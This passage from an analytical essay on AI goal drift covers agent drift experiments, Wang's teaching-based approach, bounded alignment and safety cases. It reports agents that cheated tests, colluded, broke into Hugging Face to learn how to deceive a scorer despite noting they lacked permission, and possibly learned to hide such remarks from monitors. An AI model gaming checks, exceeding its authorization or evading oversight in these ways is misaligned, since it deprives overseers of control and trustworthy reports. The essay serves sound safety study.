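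The newer models did worse when they took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had run for 30 steps, with the record of its drift in their context windows. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Models that write out their reasoning before they act did better, though some identified the right goal and still pursued it poorly. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the assigned goal. In a harder test, the models took over after GPT-4o mini had pursued low emissions as a temporary goal for 32 steps. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others put new money into profitable shares but didn't sell the shares bought earlier for their low emissions.

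These results also suggest imitation, because the same models had kept to their goal when they started from scratch. But some of the drift may have come from misunderstanding. GPT-5-mini followed its goal perfectly only after the researchers told it that the budget it had to use included shares it already held.

In another test, Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt partway through, replacing the goal of profit with low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the reasoning version of Sonnet usually switched to low emissions. How closely an agent followed the system prompt didn't reliably predict how well it would resist drift. Qwen3-235B followed the prompt more often than most of the other models when a user openly contradicted it, yet it was among those that drifted most easily after a takeover.

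Another experiment simulated an emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Critically ill patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step, and messages urged the agents to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models kept to the insurance rule, and when given GPT-4o mini's record, most returned to the assigned goal better than they had in the fund experiment. Drift here meant treating sicker patients sooner, so a low drift score means that an agent followed its assigned goal, whether or not that goal was good.

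Training may also lead an agent to depart from its prompt. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested three models on three pairs of values. The agents readily broke instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted pressure to give up either. The study did only a limited analysis of causes. If these values came from training and count as initial goals, the agents were favouring one initial goal over another, which does not require a derived goal to override the goal it came from.

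Drift doesn't necessarily keep growing. *Drift No More?* (2025) used text-rewriting tasks and simulated users to measure how far models departed from a reference that stayed consistent with the user's goal. The gap levelled off, and reminders of the goal made it smaller. Hahm and colleagues had also suggested reminders for NARS.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In these experiments, the researchers supplied both competing goals. But in July 2026, agents at OpenAI produced goals that nobody had assigned. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its agents could attack software. Each agent had to obtain a hidden piece of data, called a flag, by using one particular weakness in a target program. The instructions allowed no other method, and OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. Instead, about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined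 an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent a small team to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, drew on about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files. In a shorter summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) describes the attack as an offshoot of the agents' efforts to help one another cheat. Their findings suggest roughly this chain of goals:

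1. The assigned goal was to obtain the flag through the specified weakness. For an estimated 30–40% of the target programs, this was impossible.
2. Many agents with impossible tasks began looking for another way to get a passing score. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task.
3. They believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag they had obtained this way, so they tried to find a way to deceive it.
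4. To deceive the scorer, they wanted to know how it worked.
5. They thought Hugging Face might hold useful information about it, so they broke in.

From the third step on, the agents derived each goal from an earlier goal and a belief, as in Wang's account. The crucial belief was that OpenAI was running that check. According to the investigators, it wasn't, so the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had. Many of the agents also had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help.

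The investigators had an AI system classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent. It classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 as interested in shared equipment or passwords, which would be useful for many purposes. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported early on that the agents had broken in to steal solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think that learning about the scorer mattered more.

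Some agents put their own assigned tasks at risk to help the others. One still had a large working budget left when other agents urged it to end its run early, as an experiment that might reveal how the scorer worked. It eventually agreed, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It thought the scorer would disqualify it anyway for having seen a flag it hadn't obtained properly. That belief was false too, so the agent had agreed to give up a task it could still have passed by cheating.

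The team had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to produce these findings. The same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that one investigator half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the classification of motives carefully. An agent's written reasoning may also be an incomplete or misleading account of why it acted.

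### Where the passing score came from

The second step in the chain doesn't follow from the first. Cheating to get a passing score isn't a means of obtaining the flag in the permitted way, so the agents can't have derived that goal from the assigned goal as literally stated.

Part of the explanation may be that the test was badly specified. Wijk and colleagues say that impossible tasks drive agents to search widely for ways to cheat. An agent given such a task could have reported that it was impossible, but it could not have got the flag without breaking the instructions. This helps explain why agents looked for alternatives, but not why they went on after recognising that an alternative was forbidden. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The investigators found that such hesitation very rarely changed what agents did.

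The behaviour may also have come from training. If OpenAI rewarded its models for passing tests, they may have learned to aim for a pass whether or not they had done the work properly. They may have learned to cooperate in a similar way. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, and Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that agents were already leaving notes for one another during training runs in May. But this explanation remains a hypothesis, because the investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training.

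On this reading, the agents had at least two initial goals, one from the prompt and one from training. Breaking into Hugging Face conflicted with the first but was a mistaken attempt to serve the second. If so, OpenAI didn't know all the initial goals it had given its agents, a problem that comes before the one Wang describes.

Some agents may just have been following instructions. Of the 100 agents in the sample, 25 cited an assignment from another agent or a division of labour. For them, attacking Hugging Face was an assigned goal, even though another agent had derived it.

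Better information would have solved only part of the problem. If someone had told the agents that OpenAI wasn't checking how they obtained their flags, they would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face. But they would probably still have submitted the flags and passed by cheating, because their decision to cheat didn't depend on the false belief that OpenAI was checking.

### What the evidence can support

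The break-in shows that capable agents can produce goals that conflict with their assigned task. It also shows that these agents had no effective guarantee of consistency, but it can't prove that such a guarantee is impossible, because a better design might have prevented the break-in.

Successful tests can't guarantee that an agent won't drift, either. By the same calculation as for the hospital robot, ten runs without drift are consistent with a drift rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence, and even 240 such runs are consistent with a rate of up to about 1.2%. And the break-in began in a situation OpenAI hadn't planned for, in which agents had impossible tasks and could talk to one another.

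The shorter argument, which doesn't depend on NARS, fits this case only in part. The agents did meet unforeseen circumstances and act on false beliefs, but the argument is about conflicts a machine fails to notice. Many of these agents noticed the conflict with their instructions and carried on, so ignorance can't explain what they did.

The case is weaker evidence for the parts of Wang's theory that depend on how NARS works. Information about the scorer seemed likely to help hundreds of agents with different tasks, so many goals may have supported the attack at once, as with driving at top speed in the hospital example. But these agents have no desire-values to inspect, and their records don't show whether they joined because the attack seemed useful for so many tasks or because so many other agents were already taking part.

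## What follows for building friendly systems

If choosing an AGI's initial goals can't guarantee that it will be friendly, its builders need another way to influence the goals it develops. Wang proposes teaching, writing in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that people can't design a human-friendly AI but "have to teach an AI to be human-friendly".

Wang starts from the premise that intelligence is morally neutral. The program that makes a system intelligent works the same way whatever goals and beliefs it handles, so a system's level of intelligence doesn't help predict whether it will be kind. A hospital and a gang of burglars could run their robots on identical copies of NARS, and the robots would behave differently mainly because they had different experiences. Wang concludes that people have to control an intelligent system's experience to control its behaviour.

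Initial goals still matter on this view. Wang would give a new system goals and beliefs in the spirit of Asimov's laws, along with many more detailed rules. But he treats them as equivalent to early experience, which later experience can revise.

### Five stages in a system's life

Wang describes five stages that a NARS system goes through. For the hospital robot, they might look like this:

| Stage | In the hospital robot | Who controls it |
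|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic core | The inference rules and the procedures that manage memory and time | The designers, who fix it for life |
| Executable operations | Driving, gripping, calling the lift | The designers, though the robot may gain or lose tools |
| Initial memory | A floor plan and the goal of letting patients sleep | The designers at first, then experience |
| Education | Practice deliveries with a nurse on an empty ward | The teachers |
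| Exploration | Work on the open wards | Nobody fully |

Education and exploration can alternate, so the robot might return to the empty ward for more lessons. Once it has learned enough, engineers can copy its memory into other robots, which don't need to be taught. But the teachers couldn't have produced that memory by typing in a long list of goals and beliefs. Wang explains that a system's memory also contains things that no lesson expresses directly, because the system organises what it is taught instead of just recording it.

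Unlike a well-brought-up child, a well-trained machine can be copied, which is an advantage. But the copies would also share every mistake. If the first robot had wrongly learned that all blood samples should be kept on ice, its copies would spoil potassium tests in 500 hospitals.

The core is also less neutral than Wang suggests. It includes settings such as the threshold T, and a robot with a very low threshold would act on weak reasons whatever its teachers taught it. Xu's button-pressing system had accurate beliefs about the button but could still hurt itself because of how its rules handled avoidance. In a later lecture in *Artificial General Intelligence*, Wang, Hammer and Johansson (2022) more cautiously call intelligence and morality "largely independent", and expect design, configuration, education, socialization and evolution to deal with moral problems together.

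### Letting a dangerous goal form

Omohundro expected almost any AGI to want more resources, and Wang's answer was to let such a goal form but keep it from becoming dominant. This makes sense for the hospital robot, which would never charge its battery if it didn't want electricity. A ban would also be hard to write, since the robot might acquire resources by collecting keys, storing ice or borrowing another robot.

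Education could supply the restraint, but the arithmetic of NARS makes this demanding. In the earlier example, ten initial goals gave the goal of acquiring resources 42.6 units of positive evidence. Suppose the teachers want another goal, respecting other people's property, to hold it back. The negative evidence has a confidence of

c = c_g × c_b

where c_g is the confidence of the property goal's desire-value and c_b is the confidence of the belief that taking resources violates it. If c_b is 0.9, c stays below 0.9 however strongly the robot wants to respect property. That amounts to less than nine units of evidence, so the expectation of acquiring resources can't fall below about 0.82.

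If c_g and c_b are both 0.99, the negative evidence rises to 49 units and the expectation falls to 0.46, which is too low to pass any threshold above 0.5. But a confidence of 0.99 takes 99 units of evidence, so the robot may need about 99 independent lessons in how taking things harms their owners. The restraint also may not last, because the expectation rises to 0.51 if the robot finds two more goals that resources would serve.

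The lessons also have to teach the robot to distinguish harmful ways of taking resources from harmless ones. A general belief that taking resources is wrong would stop it from unplugging a ventilator to charge its battery, but would also stop it from using its own socket. Even the right belief helps only if the robot considers it before acting.

### Safe Baby AGI

Three years after his letters to Muehlhauser, Wang and two colleagues in Reykjavik set out a fuller proposal in *Safe Baby AGI*, a four-page conference paper (Bieger, Thórisson and Wang, 2015). They argue that any practical AGI will start out knowing very little, like the "child" machine Alan Turing proposed in 1950. They conclude that it will be fairly harmless at first and that people will have time to bring it up well.

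The main opponents of Bieger and his colleagues fear a "fast takeoff", in which an AI improves itself within hours or days, before anyone can react. Bieger's group answers that such growth requires hardware, software, knowledge or skills, which developers can withhold. For example, a system that can read can acquire vast amounts of knowledge if it can also use the internet, so developers should be careful about letting it do so. The group would also confine the system, let it act in virtual worlds, monitor it and reset it when necessary.

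A baby AGI can't talk its guards into releasing it or hide how clever it is, so the usual objection to confinement doesn't apply to it. Even the most dramatic forecasts don't have a system going from harmless to world-threatening in a single step, so its developers should be able to see trouble coming. The paper recommends letting the system develop only as far as they are comfortable with.

An AGI's teachers would show it peaceful ways to achieve its goals and avoid training it in harmful skills. They would also teach it what to value, explain the risks of aggression and guide it through stages of moral development. Bieger and colleagues doubt that a fallible system with many goals would necessarily see people as rivals. It might be too busy to consider the idea, or it might value them as partners. Attacking them would also risk its own destruction, since it couldn't know whether a more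 powerful AI was hidden and ready to attack it.

The Future of Life Institute describes a related project that aims to grow an agent "from baby beginnings". The project's researchers want to teach and test the agent in complex environments it hasn't seen before, rather than rely on a mathematical proof alone.

These proposals require people to notice when the system is about to become dangerous and to teach it good values before then. But today's language models absorb an enormous amount of text before anyone trains them to behave well. By the time OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they could read, had found a way onto the internet and were taking a test of their ability to attack software.

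The break-in doesn't refute *Safe Baby AGI*, because OpenAI wasn't following the paper's advice. But a developer who follows it and withholds reading or internet access has a much less useful product, and will be tempted to abandon the advice when a competitor ignores it.

### What teachers can't control

Wang admits that nobody can fully control what an intelligent system experiences, so education has the same gap he finds in design. The teachers choose the lessons, but the robot will also learn from patients, visitors and broken lifts.

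Even complete control over the lessons wouldn't ensure that the robot learns the intended goals, because it has to interpret what it is taught. Suppose a nurse praises it whenever it drives slowly past sleeping patients. It might learn that their sleep matters, or only that this nurse likes slow robots. Both conclusions fit every lesson, but they lead to different behaviour when she is away. She could test for this by watching through a camera, but then the robot might learn to behave well near cameras. Extra lessons can rule out some misunderstandings, but never all.

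Later experience can also outweigh the lessons, since a busy robot may soon make more trips than it had lessons. Wang says education can't be a one-time event, and that teachers, like parents, should be ready for surprises.

Teaching still has an advantage over choosing initial goals and not intervening afterward, because the teachers can see some of the goals the robot derives and correct them while the damage is small. Goal alienation might even help. The robot might start being considerate to earn praise, then come to value being considerate in itself and continue even when the nurse has gone home, much as Allport's young mother came to love her child. But its teachers couldn't choose which derived goals would become independent.

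The comparison with parents also leaves out children's innate traits. One LessWrong reader of Muehlhauser and Wang argued that drives and physical limits make most people fairly predictable. People tend to be sociable and to fear authority, for example, but a machine might not. Another reader replied that engineers could build in these tendencies and could control a machine's upbringing more easily than a child's, by monitoring its thoughts, raising it in a virtual world and making more copies of the designs that turned out well.

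That reply gives up part of Wang's position, because if a machine needs the right innate drives before anyone can teach it, friendliness depends partly on design. Choosing the best-behaved students can also fail. If 90 out of 100 robots care about patients and the other ten behave well only when watched, all 100 will pass. The teachers would have to read the robots' thoughts to tell them apart, which would be easier in NARS than in a language model.

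### Whether safety research can come first

The reader who pointed out that machines lack children's drives also argued that if building an AGI is like raising a child, but with a far less certain result, then building one sounds irresponsible. Wang's argument might be a reason not to fund a search for guaranteed safety, the reader wrote, but it was not a reason to keep funding work on making AGI more capable. Others asked who could cut enough of that funding to stop progress worldwide, and doubted that one funder acting alone would achieve much.

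A risk nobody can rule out is a reason for caution. Whether it is a strong enough reason to stop depends on the size of the risk and on what people would lose by stopping. In their lecture, Wang and colleagues accept that the decision requires weighing pros and cons. They mention two possible benefits of going ahead, a better understanding of the mind and technologies that might solve vital human problems, but they don't quantify the benefits or the risks.

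Muehlhauser wanted researchers to work out how to make AGI safe before they worked out how to build it. He wrote that nearly all the money was going to capabilities, even though some safety problems would arise with almost any design. For example, people would have to find out what humans want before they could tell a machine to do it. When Wang argued that safety would improve only through more research on all related topics, Muehlhauser asked whether that included research on making bird flu more deadly.

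Wang replied that nobody had the evidence to ask others to slow down. He thought researchers could learn little about the safety of an AGI without knowing how it worked, and that conclusions about AIXI, which has infinite computing power, hardly applied to NARS. He also doubted that anyone could prove a theory of AGI education in advance, and thought people would learn most of it from "baby AGIs", as parents learn from their children.

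Muehlhauser's institute, MIRI, later conceded part of this. In its technical research agenda, MIRI says that most of the work of aligning smarter-than-human systems is difficult or impossible to begin without working designs. It therefore concentrates on problems that researchers can already make progress on and that almost any advanced system would face. *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering* offers a precedent from computer security. Researchers successfully studied covert channels, which pass information by means that a system's designers never meant for communication, decades before anyone saw one in the wild.

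Later work on both sides suggests that each man was partly right. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff could analyse the Löbian obstacle with logic alone. But other researchers ran an agent and found evidence that it could drift from its goal by copying its own earlier behaviour, which would have been hard to predict from theory.

Testing a system that improves as it runs can be dangerous, because the test might turn into a release. One LessWrong reader suggested calculating how quickly a program could become more capable than a person. If it needed at least 35 minutes, it would be safe to run for half an hour. Another replied that an unusually quick learner might need far less time than the average, and recommended stopping after a minute. Neither limit is much use without some theory of how the program learns. Wang may be right that researchers need working systems to study, but they also need some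 safety theory before they switch on the more capable ones.

### Bounded alignment

Ali Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, also rejects perfect safety. In *Bounded Alignment* (2025), he proposes that an AGI's behaviour should almost always be acceptable, though not necessarily ideal, to almost everyone it affects. He thinks people should expect no more of an AGI than of well-behaved humans and trained animals. He models the term "bounded alignment" on Simon's "bounded rationality".

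Minai's reasons overlap with Wang's. The agent will meet situations nobody anticipated, its values may change as it learns, and people don't agree on which values it should have. But his main argument is that the abilities that make an agent useful also make it dangerous. Even a robot waiter would need autonomy, imagination and the ability to set its own goals, or it would keep asking for instructions. An agent with those abilities can also disobey and deceive. Minai concludes that designers have to trade some obedience and honesty for performance.

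A machine that knew more would avoid some of the mistakes that concern Wang, such as putting potassium samples on ice. But more knowledge would not ease Minai's trade-off, and it might make the machine better at deceiving people.

Minai's conclusion, like Wang's, is partly true by definition. He defines general intelligence as the ability to exploit an environment on the agent's *own* behalf, so an obedient machine that only served others wouldn't fully qualify, however many problems it could solve. Also, being able to deceive people doesn't imply being inclined to, just as patients have good reason to trust a skilled surgeon even though she knows how to kill them.

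He makes three proposals for achieving bounded alignment:

- People and machines should be able to understand each other's minds.
- Machines should have innate features that make them easier to teach and correct, some of them perhaps unchangeable.
- Ethics should be part of a machine's training from the beginning.

Companies now train a powerful model first and improve its behaviour afterwards, which he compares to civilising an adult raised by wolves. He would instead teach a machine values in stages as its abilities grow, until it found breaking them intolerable.

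Minai's approach is close to the one in *Safe Baby AGI*, but he relies more on innate character than Wang does. He wants machines to resemble animals more closely, which would make them easier to understand. But the animal drives he considers essential include self-preservation, one of the drives that worried Omohundro. Minai doesn't claim his approach is safe. He expects even deeply embedded values to fail sometimes under stress or bad influences, and says people must either accept the risk or hope that true AGI never arrives.

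His standard is hard to apply without numbers. If "almost always" means 99.9% of actions, a hospital robot that takes 1,000 actions a day will do something unacceptable about once a day. That might be fine if it spills a pudding, but not if it delivers the wrong drug. "Almost everyone" could also exclude the same person every time, such as a deaf patient who never hears the robot coming.

### Evidence in place of a guarantee

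Engineers in other industries have long had to justify using dangerous systems without absolute proof that they are safe. One of their methods is the *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For the hospital robot, the claim might be that it can deliver blood on three named wards with less than a stated chance of serious harm. Test results, limits on what the robot can do and plans for stopping it would support that claim.

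Two months after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI, the company responsible for the agents, adopted this as an aim. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for good results) on a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

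OpenAI's guidelines cover how a model is trained, contained and monitored. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends that developers remove training tasks that reward cheating, attack their own test environments to find gaps, keep records that nobody can alter, and track whether a model recognises that it is being tested. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of a finished model.

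卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how people would check the argument. Someone outside the team that wrote it looks for flaws and prepares a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run.

The dissenting report matters because a safety case can itself be wrong. Suppose it puts the chance of a serious incident at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument has a hole, in which case the real figure is one in 1,000. The overall chance is

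0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

or about 11 in a million. About ten of those 11 come from the possible hole, so the hospital would gain more by looking for holes than by refining the original estimate.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the guidelines but doesn't think following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on a list of known risks. He would also count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if something prevented it.

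It also matters who checks the evidence. In November, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations assess its models and safeguards. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, this falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed from at least one assessor's reports. Internal criticism may also be at risk. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed, say in their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals left former colleagues afraid to speak. Jasmine Wang had helped lead the safety-case programme. The letter gives only one side of a dispute, but allowing dissenting reports does little good if staff are afraid to write them.

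By then, OpenAI had started to use safety cases. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says that it can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm during training, so it keeps its most capable models off the live internet and has them try to break out. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that in December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross a set capability threshold. The proposal resembles the advice in *Safe Baby AGI* to let a system develop only as far as people are comfortable with.

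### Which failures the evidence can cover

A safety case for the hospital robot would have to address false beliefs, changed circumstances, derived goals that remain after the goals they came from are gone, and derived goals that take priority over initial ones. Evidence can cover some of these problems much better than others.

The loss of a parent goal is the easiest to test. Engineers can cancel the blood deliveries and see whether the robot stops fetching ice. If it stops in each of 300 trials, they can be 95% confident that it would keep fetching ice in fewer than 1% of similar cases. They can repeat the test with other goals, and after the robot has pursued them for longer.

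Engineers can also test what happens when goals conflict, by giving the robot an urgent sample when the ice is running low. Monitoring can help, because a system that knowingly sets a goal aside may leave signs that it did. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that they had no permission to do so, and an effective monitor could have raised the alarm. But a model might learn to leave out such remarks. To avoid teaching it to do this, OpenAI recommends hiding its reasoning from the automatic graders that score its work. According to InfoCom, OpenAI has also found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

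False beliefs are harder to catch in this way, because the robot sees no conflict. Its record would say that it was packing the samples in ice to keep them fit for testing, and a monitor looking for bad intentions would find none. One of OpenAI's outside assessors, Apollo Research, will examine four claims:

- Training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests don't provoke them to do so.
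- They haven't tried to do so during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

All four could be true of a robot that spoiled every potassium sample. To discover the mistake, the hospital would have to check the results of the robot's work, for instance by having the laboratory report every unusable sample. Such checks would reveal only the kinds of errors that someone had thought to measure.

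A change in circumstances can invalidate the evidence, as when a ward switches from liver patients to kidney patients after the tests. OpenAI's guidelines include a plan to pause every affected training run when someone discovers a problem that could undermine its safety case. A hospital could suspend the robot's deliveries whenever a ward changed its patients or tests, but only if the staff realised that the change mattered.

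Containment can limit damage whatever the cause, so it is useful against failures that nobody foresaw. It suits a model in training better than a robot at work, because a robot that delivers blood can't do its job while engineers keep it on an empty ward.
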